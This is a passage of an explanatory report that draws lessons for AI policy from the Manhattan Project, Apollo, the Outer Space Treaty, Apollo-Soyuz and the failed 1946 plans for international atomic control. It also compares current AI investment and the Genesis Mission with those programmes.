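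The silence may have greatly hindered Germany's reactor work. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. He reluctantly kept this secret. German physicists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians are less sure, because German army scientists seem to have known that purer graphite could work and judged heavy water cheaper.

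The halt in publication also risked exposing the secret work, because rivals could notice that a whole field had gone quiet at once and infer why. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched Western journals for reactions to his own work and noticed that the leading scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the Americans had a secret programme, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one. Soviet spies had already reported on British research, so the letter probably mattered less than it might seem.

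### Army money, company plants

The US government began to treat the atomic bomb as urgent only in 1941, when British calculations showed that several kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough to make one. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms inside reactors. Producing either material required factories far beyond what a university could build, so in 1942 President Roosevelt handed the work to the Army. General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers took command in September. Within days he secured the right to claim top priority for materials, ahead of other war production.

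The Army chose the sites and paid for the project, but it contracted out most of the science and manufacturing. Universities ran the laboratories, and industrial companies built and operated the plants.

| Facility | Task | Operator | Cost to end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 by gas diffusion | Union Carbide | $512 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Separating uranium-235 with magnets | Tennessee Eastman | $478 million |
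| Hanford, Washington State | Making plutonium in reactors | DuPont | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | University of California | $74 million |

Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's *The New World* (1962), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, puts the cost of the whole project at about $1.9 billion. Los Alamos, the best-known part, accounted for only 4% of that. Vincent Jones's official Army history, *Manhattan* (1985), gives a peak workforce of about 129,000 in June 1944, of whom some 84,500 were construction workers. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates the cost at roughly 0.4% of US national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today.

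DuPont did not want to take on the plutonium plant, because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War for its profits on explosives, and its engineers thought the plant might fail or blow up. It agreed on condition that the government covered its costs and losses, and it took a fixed fee of one dollar. It also gave up any patents and said it wanted to leave the field after the war, which it did in 1946. Groves recalled in his memoirs that government auditors asked for 33 cents back because the contract had ended early. Other companies took ordinary fees. Tennessee Eastman, for example, received $22,500 a month plus a sum for each production unit it ran.

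Because the government controlled the patents, no firm could use wartime inventions to monopolize a future nuclear industry, and the government did not have to bargain for access to its own weapon. Contractors also had one less reason to hide results from each other. DuPont, for instance, could share what it knew about reactors with the Chicago physicists without giving away a product it hoped to sell.

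Under Groves's policy of compartmentalisation, each person learned only what the job required, and most workers at Oak Ridge did not know that they were making material for a bomb. Many scientists hated this, arguing that people who cannot see the whole problem make mistakes and duplicate each other's work. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won a partial exception that let his scientists discuss the whole design at a weekly meeting on site. This probably helped them change course in 1944, when their first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable.

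Scientists, government and industry kept working together because they had a common enemy, and because the state took nearly all the risk and was the only customer. Congress was barely involved. Groves's superiors hid the money in other budget lines and, in 1944, told only a few congressional leaders what it was for.

### The Quebec Agreement

Britain had helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible, but in January 1943 the US government cut the British off from most of the project's information. American officials suspected the British wanted to use what they learned for their own industry after the war. Winston Churchill protested, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed an agreement at Quebec to resume cooperation.

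Britain and the United States each promised never to use the bomb against the other, to use it on anyone else only with the other's consent, and to share information with third parties only if both agreed. Churchill left it to the American president to decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work. The agreement restrained both countries as well as mobilising them, since each leader gave up some freedom to use the weapon. In July 1945 the British formally consented to its use against Japan.

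The agreement was weak because it rested on two men. Congress did not know about it, and in 1946 passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain. The British then built their own bomb and tested it in 1952. An agreement that depends on secrecy and personal trust can start quickly, but it may not outlast the people who made it.

### What the scientists could not change

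Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, thought that the Western allies should tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready. He reasoned that Stalin would distrust any later offer to control the bomb if he first learned of it from its use. Churchill received Bohr coldly in May 1944. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but the following month he and Churchill rejected the idea and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so trying to keep it secret from him achieved much less than the two leaders supposed.

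The project also outlasted its original purpose. Many of the physicists had joined because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building one, but hardly any of the physicists left and the work did not slow down.

In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. The Franck Report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. Days later four scientists appointed to advise the War Department, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war. Szilard then collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused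 detailed, public surrender terms. Groves held the petition back until the start of August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The scientists failed partly because they disagreed, which let the government choose the advice it preferred. Compartmentalisation made this worse, since dissenters could not appeal to the public or speak freely to colleagues at other sites. The scientists had also lost their leverage, because a physicist could have delayed the project by refusing to join in 1942, but by July 1945 the Army had a working bomb.

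### What they won in 1946

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, and Congress needed people who could explain the bomb. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run a new atomic commission and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the project's laboratories organised against it, went to Washington and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. They supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

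The Act put five civilians in charge of an Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project's plants and laboratories the following January. This was a real but incomplete victory for the specialists. Reports of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed Congress, and the final law gave the military a liaison committee and made a wide range of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. It also kept fissile material under government ownership, so companies remained contractors.

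The scientists won civilian control but not openness. They had more influence over a domestic law than over the use of the bomb because Congress debates laws in public, where expert knowledge can change votes. Their ideas also shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

### How the secret got out

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the project with the British mission that the Quebec Agreement had made possible. He worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on information as well. They acted out of sympathy with the Soviet Union or fear of an American monopoly, not for money. Guarding the site against outsiders could not stop them, because the project needed them to work inside it.

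The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the Nagasaki design, on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets only a year or two, because they still had to find uranium and build reactors themselves.

Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a lesson for AI from this. If a developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas, its rivals would never be far behind. It should therefore do safety research early, because it might not have time at the end. The lesson may be even stronger for AI, because someone who steals a finished model's weights has the product itself, whereas Fuchs could hand over only a design.

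### A Manhattan Project for AI

*U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommends two steps towards a Manhattan-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. Groves had similar powers, though today's companies would presumably not accept a one-dollar fee. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

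The case for a Manhattan Project for AI is that superintelligence could be as decisive as the bomb, and that someone will build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects countries with superintelligence to dominate those without it. Dario Amodei, who now wants companies to slow down, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A state project might also guard models better than companies do, and could make rival American developers pool their hardware instead of racing each other.

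Critics doubt there is a race to win. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the commission's evidence "threadbare", and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chessen and Martell object to using the Manhattan Project as a model because AGI would have thousands of uses, whereas an atomic bomb has one. They expect the advantage to go to the country that spreads AGI best through its economy. They also warn that a contest to build power plants and data centres would suit China, which builds both quickly.

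The Trump administration's Genesis Mission borrows the Manhattan Project's name more than its method. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order the president signed on 24 November 2025, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, in charge of a platform that combines federal supercomputers and scientific data with AI agents. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, stresses in *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (FedScoop) that it is AI "for science, for engineering".

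The Genesis Mission is not a project to build AGI. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies are still developing their own models for their own customers. Groves's contractors gave up their patents, while Trump's order requires the energy secretary to set rules for licensing, trade secrets and commercial use. The government probably has to offer such terms to work with companies that already have what it wants.

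The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by late November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing and access to models. Even if all this money were for a single year, it would be less than a tenth of the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell's comparison implies.

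Unlike Groves, Gil has to make his case in public. He says he is "limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress have rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million. Gil also has to answer reports, which he disputes, that his office is diverting other research money to the mission.

### Would such a project defeat itself?

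Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its first owner disarm everyone else, and governments know this, an American project to build it gives China good reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds.

They consider three reasons China might not attack and find a problem with each. China might not have realized what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be visible from its energy use and supply chains. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security doesn't help much either, because keeping China from stealing the research would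 protect the American lead but give China more reason to attack.

The wartime history supports part of this. Spies eroded the American lead, and Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. There was also sabotage, but the Allies carried it out. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that supplied Germany's heavy water. But the two sides were already at war, so the raid could not start one, and Germany had no realistic way to strike the American project's plants in Tennessee. An American AI project would begin in peacetime, and its main rival would have nuclear missiles.

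The argument assumes that AI will give a decisive advantage. If AI brings only gradual gains, China has less reason to attack, though America also has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and Genesis seems to do this. But Beijing may not see the difference, because Trump opens his order by declaring a race for "global technology dominance".

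If both governments understood the dangers, Katzke and Futerman argue, they would be in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country and a joint race 1. A lone racer should get 2 and a lone restrainer 0 (their table has these reversed, which contradicts their own explanation). If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint pays when

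10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/9.

A government would therefore need to be only about 11% confident that its rival would hold back, compared with two-thirds in the milder stag hunt described earlier. The payoffs are invented, but they show that restraint requires much less trust when a race looks disastrous even for the winner.

Another example shows why a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build one. An agreement would change that decision if Washington believed the agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, so verification matters more here than goodwill.

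Katzke and Futerman also fear the effects of victory at home. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat any foreign army would have the same power over other Americans, and a secret crash project would give the public no say in who controlled it. In 1946 Congress spent months deciding who should control the bomb, and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had to accept its decision.

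## What did Apollo coordinate, and why did the rivals not go to the Moon together?

Project Apollo, which first landed people on the Moon in July 1969, was a mobilisation like the Manhattan Project, but a civilian agency ran it in public and in peacetime. People who think about AI cite it both as an example of a state steering industry more gently and as a missed chance for rivals to work together.

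In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, and days later a US-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win. In May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Anyone would be able to see whether NASA, the US space agency, had met that goal.

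### How NASA steered its contractors

NASA planned and supervised Apollo but built little of it. According to Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon*, James Webb, who ran the agency, often said that 90–95% of the work went outside government. By the end of 1961 NASA had hired Boeing, North American and Douglas to build the three stages of the Saturn rocket, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design the guidance system.

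American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a copy of a NASA history, counts 376,700 contractor employees in 1965, ten times as many as in 1960. NASA's own staff peaked at about 36,000. Estimates of the number of firms depend on how far down the supply chain one counts. The Apollo office managed more than 500 contractors, while Charles Fishman's book *One Giant Leap*, quoted in Apollo11Space's *The Hidden Army Behind Apollo*, puts the total at about 20,000 companies.

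The contractors knew their own hardware best, so NASA needed engineers good enough to catch their mistakes. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes how Wernher von Braun's rocket team took apart and examined each second stage that North American delivered. This nearly stopped production, and Webb told von Braun that they had to trust American industry. When the two sides met to resolve the dispute, one of the engineers showed Webb a rag as an example of what they were finding inside. They compromised on a "10 percent rule", under which NASA spent a tenth of its funding on maintaining its own expertise and checking contractors' work.

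NASA borrowed its management system from the missile programmes. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile project, directed a central office with authority over everything from design to spare parts. The system treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked, so a manager who fixed two had to let the third vary. Kennedy had fixed the date and the astronauts' lives depended on reliability, so the cost rose. AI developers in a close race also face a date they can't easily move, but if their money is limited too, they have to accept lower reliability.

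Despite these checks, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. A support contractor had warned a NASA manager about the fire risk. In 1965, Phillips had also written a harsh report on North American's work. Lambright found that its message grew milder as it passed up the hierarchy, and Webb did not know the report existed. NASA's experts could find faults, but this was of limited use when their warnings did not reach the person in charge.

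NASA redesigned the spacecraft and did not fly a crew again until October 1968. It could take 21 months partly because the Soviet programme was in trouble too. When secret intelligence suggested that the Soviets were recovering and might soon send people around the Moon, NASA took a bigger risk by moving its own flight around the Moon forward to that December. The flight succeeded, but a close race encourages this kind of gamble.

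The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's total cost at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, including buildings and salaries. NASA's figure, which covers less, was $19.4 billion. At its peak in 1966, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. NASA as a whole took 5.3% of the federal budget in 1965, according to American Spacecraft.

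General Groves had hidden the Manhattan Project's money from most of Congress, but Webb had to ask Congress for NASA's every year. He spread contracts and university grants around the country, which gave many legislators a reason to support him. NASA also put its new centre for crewed spaceflight near Houston, home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the agency's budget.

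### Kennedy's offer

In Vienna in June 1961, barely a week after announcing Apollo, Kennedy suggested to Nikita Khrushchev that their countries go to the Moon together. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and finally that disarmament had to come first, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2025).

By September 1963 the prospects for cooperation looked better. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and in August they had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* reports that a senior Soviet scientist, Anatoly Blagonravov, had just told NASA that talks on a joint landing should begin once both countries had landed instruments on the Moon. Kennedy's speechwriter Arthur Schlesinger wanted a dramatic offer to Moscow for a United Nations speech, thought "what the hell", and put a joint Moon landing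 in the draft.

On 20 September Kennedy proposed "a joint expedition to the moon". *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported the same day that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had called the speech "very good".

Congress was much less pleased, partly because the White House had not warned it. Representative Olin Teague, a leading supporter of Apollo, told his staff that he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas". Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion. Kennedy had asked for $5.7 billion and eventually got $5.2 billion. Many legislators had paid for Apollo to beat the Soviets, so an offer to join them weakened the case for funding it. An AI programme funded on the grounds of competition with China would have the same problem if a president later wanted to cooperate.

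A joint programme also faced practical difficulties. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, pointed out soon afterwards that the Americans knew too little about the Soviet programme to judge what it could contribute, while the Soviets could learn a good deal from American trade magazines. He expected combining the two countries' hardware to cost more and delay a landing well into the 1970s. Moscow might also use the talks to slow the Americans while it continued alone, though he doubted this. Frye still thought the offer worth exploring if it helped to keep weapons out of space.

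Kennedy's assassination that November ended whatever chance there was of a joint mission. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been receptive, but had no personal relationship with Lyndon Johnson, and that the Soviet missile forces firmly opposed cooperation. They had an obvious reason to object, since rockets for spacecraft and warheads have much in common. A son's memoir is imperfect evidence, and some historians think Khrushchev saw the offer as a ploy to open up Soviet society.

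In September 1963 the Soviet Union had no approved programme to land people on the Moon. For years its leaders had not believed that the Americans were serious. They approved a landing programme only in August 1964, after NASA had begun to fly rockets that could lift more than Soviet ones. The United States had by then spent three years racing a rival without one. People who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence suspect that the United States is making a similar mistake today.

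### What the Outer Space Treaty settled

Kennedy's speech had a more lasting result in arms control. In it he accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons aboard spacecraft, and that October the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967.

The treaty forbids putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, and no country may claim any part of it. Each state must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and is responsible for their conduct.

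None of this slowed either country down. The treaty reduced what the winner could gain, because the first country to land could not take territory or build fortifications. Both countries also gave up little by signing. A warhead in orbit costs more than one in a silo and is harder to aim, and the treaty did not restrict ordinary missiles or spy satellites. Nor did it provide for inspecting spacecraft before launch. The Soviets went on testing a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, conceded in November 1967 that this did not violate the treaty.

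An AI agreement on the same lines would let development continue but forbid certain uses of a lead, such as disarming other nuclear powers. It would be easier to negotiate than a slowdown but harder to rely on than the space treaty, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI could safely break its promises, whereas landing on the Moon gave the United States no such power. The rule on companies looks easier to copy, since it would make the United States and China answer to each other for what their own developers do.

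### A docking system for two rivals

Once the Americans had won, the two countries found it easier to work together. In 1970 their engineers began to discuss a docking system that both could use, so that either country could rescue the other's crews. The early plan was for an Apollo spacecraft to visit a Soviet Salyut space station. In April 1972 the Soviets said this would not be possible and proposed their Soyuz spacecraft instead, according to RussianSpaceWeb. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement in Moscow the following month.

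Older docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other, so two craft with the same half could not join. The engineers designed a system with matching halves, each of which had a ring with three guide plates and a set of latches. Either craft could take the active part while the other stayed still. This also suited the diplomats, because neither superpower had to be the passive partner.

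Each country built its own half of the docking system. The Americans used hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviets an electromechanical system, but only the parts that touched had to be compatible. Neither had to show the other how the rest of its spacecraft worked. AI developers could take the same approach, for example by agreeing on a common format for incident reports without giving each other access to their models.

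The air inside the two craft was a harder problem. Apollo crews breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal atmospheric pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at full pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight across could have suffered decompression sickness, as divers do when they surface too fast. The Americans therefore built an airlock to connect the craft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz so crews could cross sooner. The two spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975.

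Such work seems to have depended on détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, rather than caused it. According to NASA, engineers held two years of detailed talks on docking before the 1972 agreement. But Nixon was already seeking better relations, and he signed the space agreement at the same summit as the ABM Treaty. Later events are better evidence. The two governments renewed their agreement in 1977 and discussed docking the American space shuttle with a Salyut station, but relations worsened and the plan came to nothing. President Reagan let the agreement lapse in 1982, after the Polish government imposed martial law.

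So the joint flight was mostly a result of détente and could not sustain it. According to Astronomy, the flight still gets some credit for the later joint shuttle missions to the Russian station Mir and for the International Space Station. When the shuttle docked with Mir in 1995, it used a descendant of the 1975 docking system. Technical cooperation apparently does not make governments want better relations, but it gives them something ready to use when they do.

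### Should AI policy copy Apollo?

Chessen and Martell reject the Manhattan Project as a model and want an Apollo-style programme instead. They argue that Americans will not trust AI from a secret military project, and cite nuclear power, whose association with weapons helped turn the public against it. Their programme would fund safety research, energy supply and alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would also help small businesses adopt AI, as government advisers once helped farmers adopt new methods.

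This list is sensible, but it does not much resemble Apollo. The Congressional Research Service compares Apollo and the Manhattan Project with the energy research Washington funded after the 1973 oil crisis. Both earlier projects had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had to serve several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell on the open market. Observers generally consider it less successful, although it cost more over 35 years than Apollo did in 14. An AI programme for schools, hospitals, small firms and national security would have the same weaknesses. Apollo's method might work better for a single part of it, such as securing frontier models against foreign spies by a fixed date.

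Chessen and Martell also hope that presenting AI as a peaceful scientific project would make conflict with China less likely. Apollo was peaceful, but the Soviets still started their own programme in response. The race was fairly safe because losing it damaged their prestige but left their nuclear deterrent intact. If Beijing believes that advanced AI could threaten its deterrent, calling the project a moonshot will not reassure it much.

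### When companies outspend the state

The larger obstacle is money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. Their guidance at the end of October added up to $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| | Apollo in its peak year, 1966 | Four companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at the time | $3.0 billion | $720–740 billion |
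| In today's dollars | About $36 billion | $720–740 billion |
| Share of US GDP | 0.4% | About 2.3% |
| Who provides the money | Congress | Companies, lenders and shareholders |

The $36 billion figure comes from applying The Planetary Society's average inflation adjustment to the peak year. The 2.3% figure is scaled up from a Wall Street Journal estimate, reported in El Diario Web's *Se invertirá más en centros de datos que en lo se gastó* (2026), that $670 billion would be 2.1% of GDP. On the same basis, a programme that took Apollo's share of the economy would now cost nearly $130 billion a year, rather than the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell suggest. The companies are spending almost six times the higher figure.

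This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because some of the money is spent abroad or on things other than AI. A more cautious comparison uses American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, which reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026 (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). It averaged 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The increase is about three times Apollo's peak share of GDP.

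NASA could direct its contractors because it paid them and was the only customer for a Moon rocket. A government that offers AI companies a few billion dollars does not have that power over them. Federal agencies have so far committed as much to the Genesis Mission as the four companies spend in a little over two days. The government can still slow or speed construction through its control of permits, federal land and much of energy policy, but these powers give it no say in how a company trains a model.

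Investors have more direct influence. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects investment by the same four companies plus Oracle to exceed their combined operating cash flow this year for the first time, which makes them more dependent on outside money. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest quarterly results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Shareholders might therefore slow the race before any government does, but they would be protecting their returns and could just as easily demand more speed.

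Checking the companies' work would cost much less than matching their investment. Strictly applying NASA's 10 percent rule would cost about $73 billion a year, which no legislature is likely to approve, but even 1 percent would pay for many government specialists. However, about one in five NASA employees left in 2025, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026), and the agency's staff of about 14,000 is the smallest since before Kennedy announced Apollo.

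Private ownership also limits what a president can offer a rival. Kennedy could propose sharing Apollo because the government owned it, and even then Congress nearly punished him for it. A president who wanted to share or slow frontier AI would first need a new law or the companies' consent, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt the offer until he had either.

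## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In 1946 the US government owned every atomic bomb in the world and the plants that made them, so it could offer to give them up without asking a company first. It made the offer to the United Nations that June, on conditions the Soviet Union would not accept. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

The diplomacy had begun well. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons and that there was no adequate defence against them. In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The US government then had to decide what to propose.

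### An owner instead of an inspector

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the question to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. He did this partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about AI. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

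The consultants began with the common idea that countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They gave it up because making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium by gas diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Talented scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a new process. A country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also be tempted to cheat.

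The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own and run everything that could lead to a bomb: the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the separation plants, the reactors that make plutonium and all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still produce medical isotopes, run small research reactors and eventually operate power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

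Under the plan, only the international authority could lawfully mine uranium, so a national uranium mine would be a "red light" whatever its stated purpose. An inspector would only have to show that the mine existed. This approach depended on the fact that nobody can make a bomb without starting from uranium. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from something as common as clay or iron.

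A country might seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not expect guards to stop it. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that the others would have similar ones to use if this happened. In effect, every major power would be about equally far from a bomb.

The 1946 plan also rested partly on a technical mistake, the hope that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a large and visible effort. This roughly works for uranium, but no practical additive does the same for plutonium. Doubts arose almost at once. A State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), describes how General Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to judge how much safety denaturing offered.

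### Who gives up what, and when

The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop when the talks began, or even when the Authority started work. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, then receive American knowledge in stages, with the design of the bomb last. The committee thought that the earliest disclosures might save a well-equipped rival one year out of five. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the American plants would still be in America, which was meant to reassure Americans but can hardly have reassured the Soviet government.

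President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and changed it. On 14 June he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) records.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack, and he wanted no Security Council member to be able to veto it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also put a survey of Soviet resources first and left mining and refining to private industry. Allowing private mining made violations harder to detect, because inspectors would again have to tell lawful mines from unlawful ones.

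Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban atomic weapons. Its signatories would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban on making or using atomic weapons |
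| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns them | Authority owns or manages them, but not mines and refineries | States keep them |
| Violations | Other states take what action they choose | Certain punishment, with no veto | National courts, and the Security Council with its veto |

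Each government's plan required the other to make concessions first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States went on making bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that other countries were not building them. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported the objection that inspection and sanctions would come only if the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely.

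Some Americans could see the Soviet side. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained to Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves. He said Washington was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Truman dismissed Wallace in September, after Wallace had publicly criticised policy towards Moscow.

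### From Bikini to the vote

On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded another under water there on 25 July. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted a larger share of atomic policy. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, took them as evidence that the United States was not serious about atomic disarmament.

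The tests were badly timed, but they probably had little effect on the outcome. Gromyko had presented his counter-proposal before the first explosion, and Stalin had stepped up the Soviet bomb programme soon after Hiroshima.

At the end of July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The two sides never got much closer that year. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October, and American officials expected a mild speech to the General Assembly. Instead, he attacked both the plan and Baruch personally.

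Baruch pressed for a vote before the Commission's membership changed in January. Gromyko cabled the draft findings to Moscow on 19 December, and the Wilson Center has published a translation. According to the findings, a ban on atomic weapons was essential, but a ban alone could not protect countries that complied from those that did not. On 30 December ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

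Winning the vote achieved very little, because the Soviet Union could veto any action in the Security Council. Without control of Soviet mines and laboratories, the Authority could not have controlled the Soviet programme, which worried Washington most. In June 1947 Moscow made a partial concession by accepting periodic inspection, but it still wanted states to own their plants. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

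### Weighing the explanations

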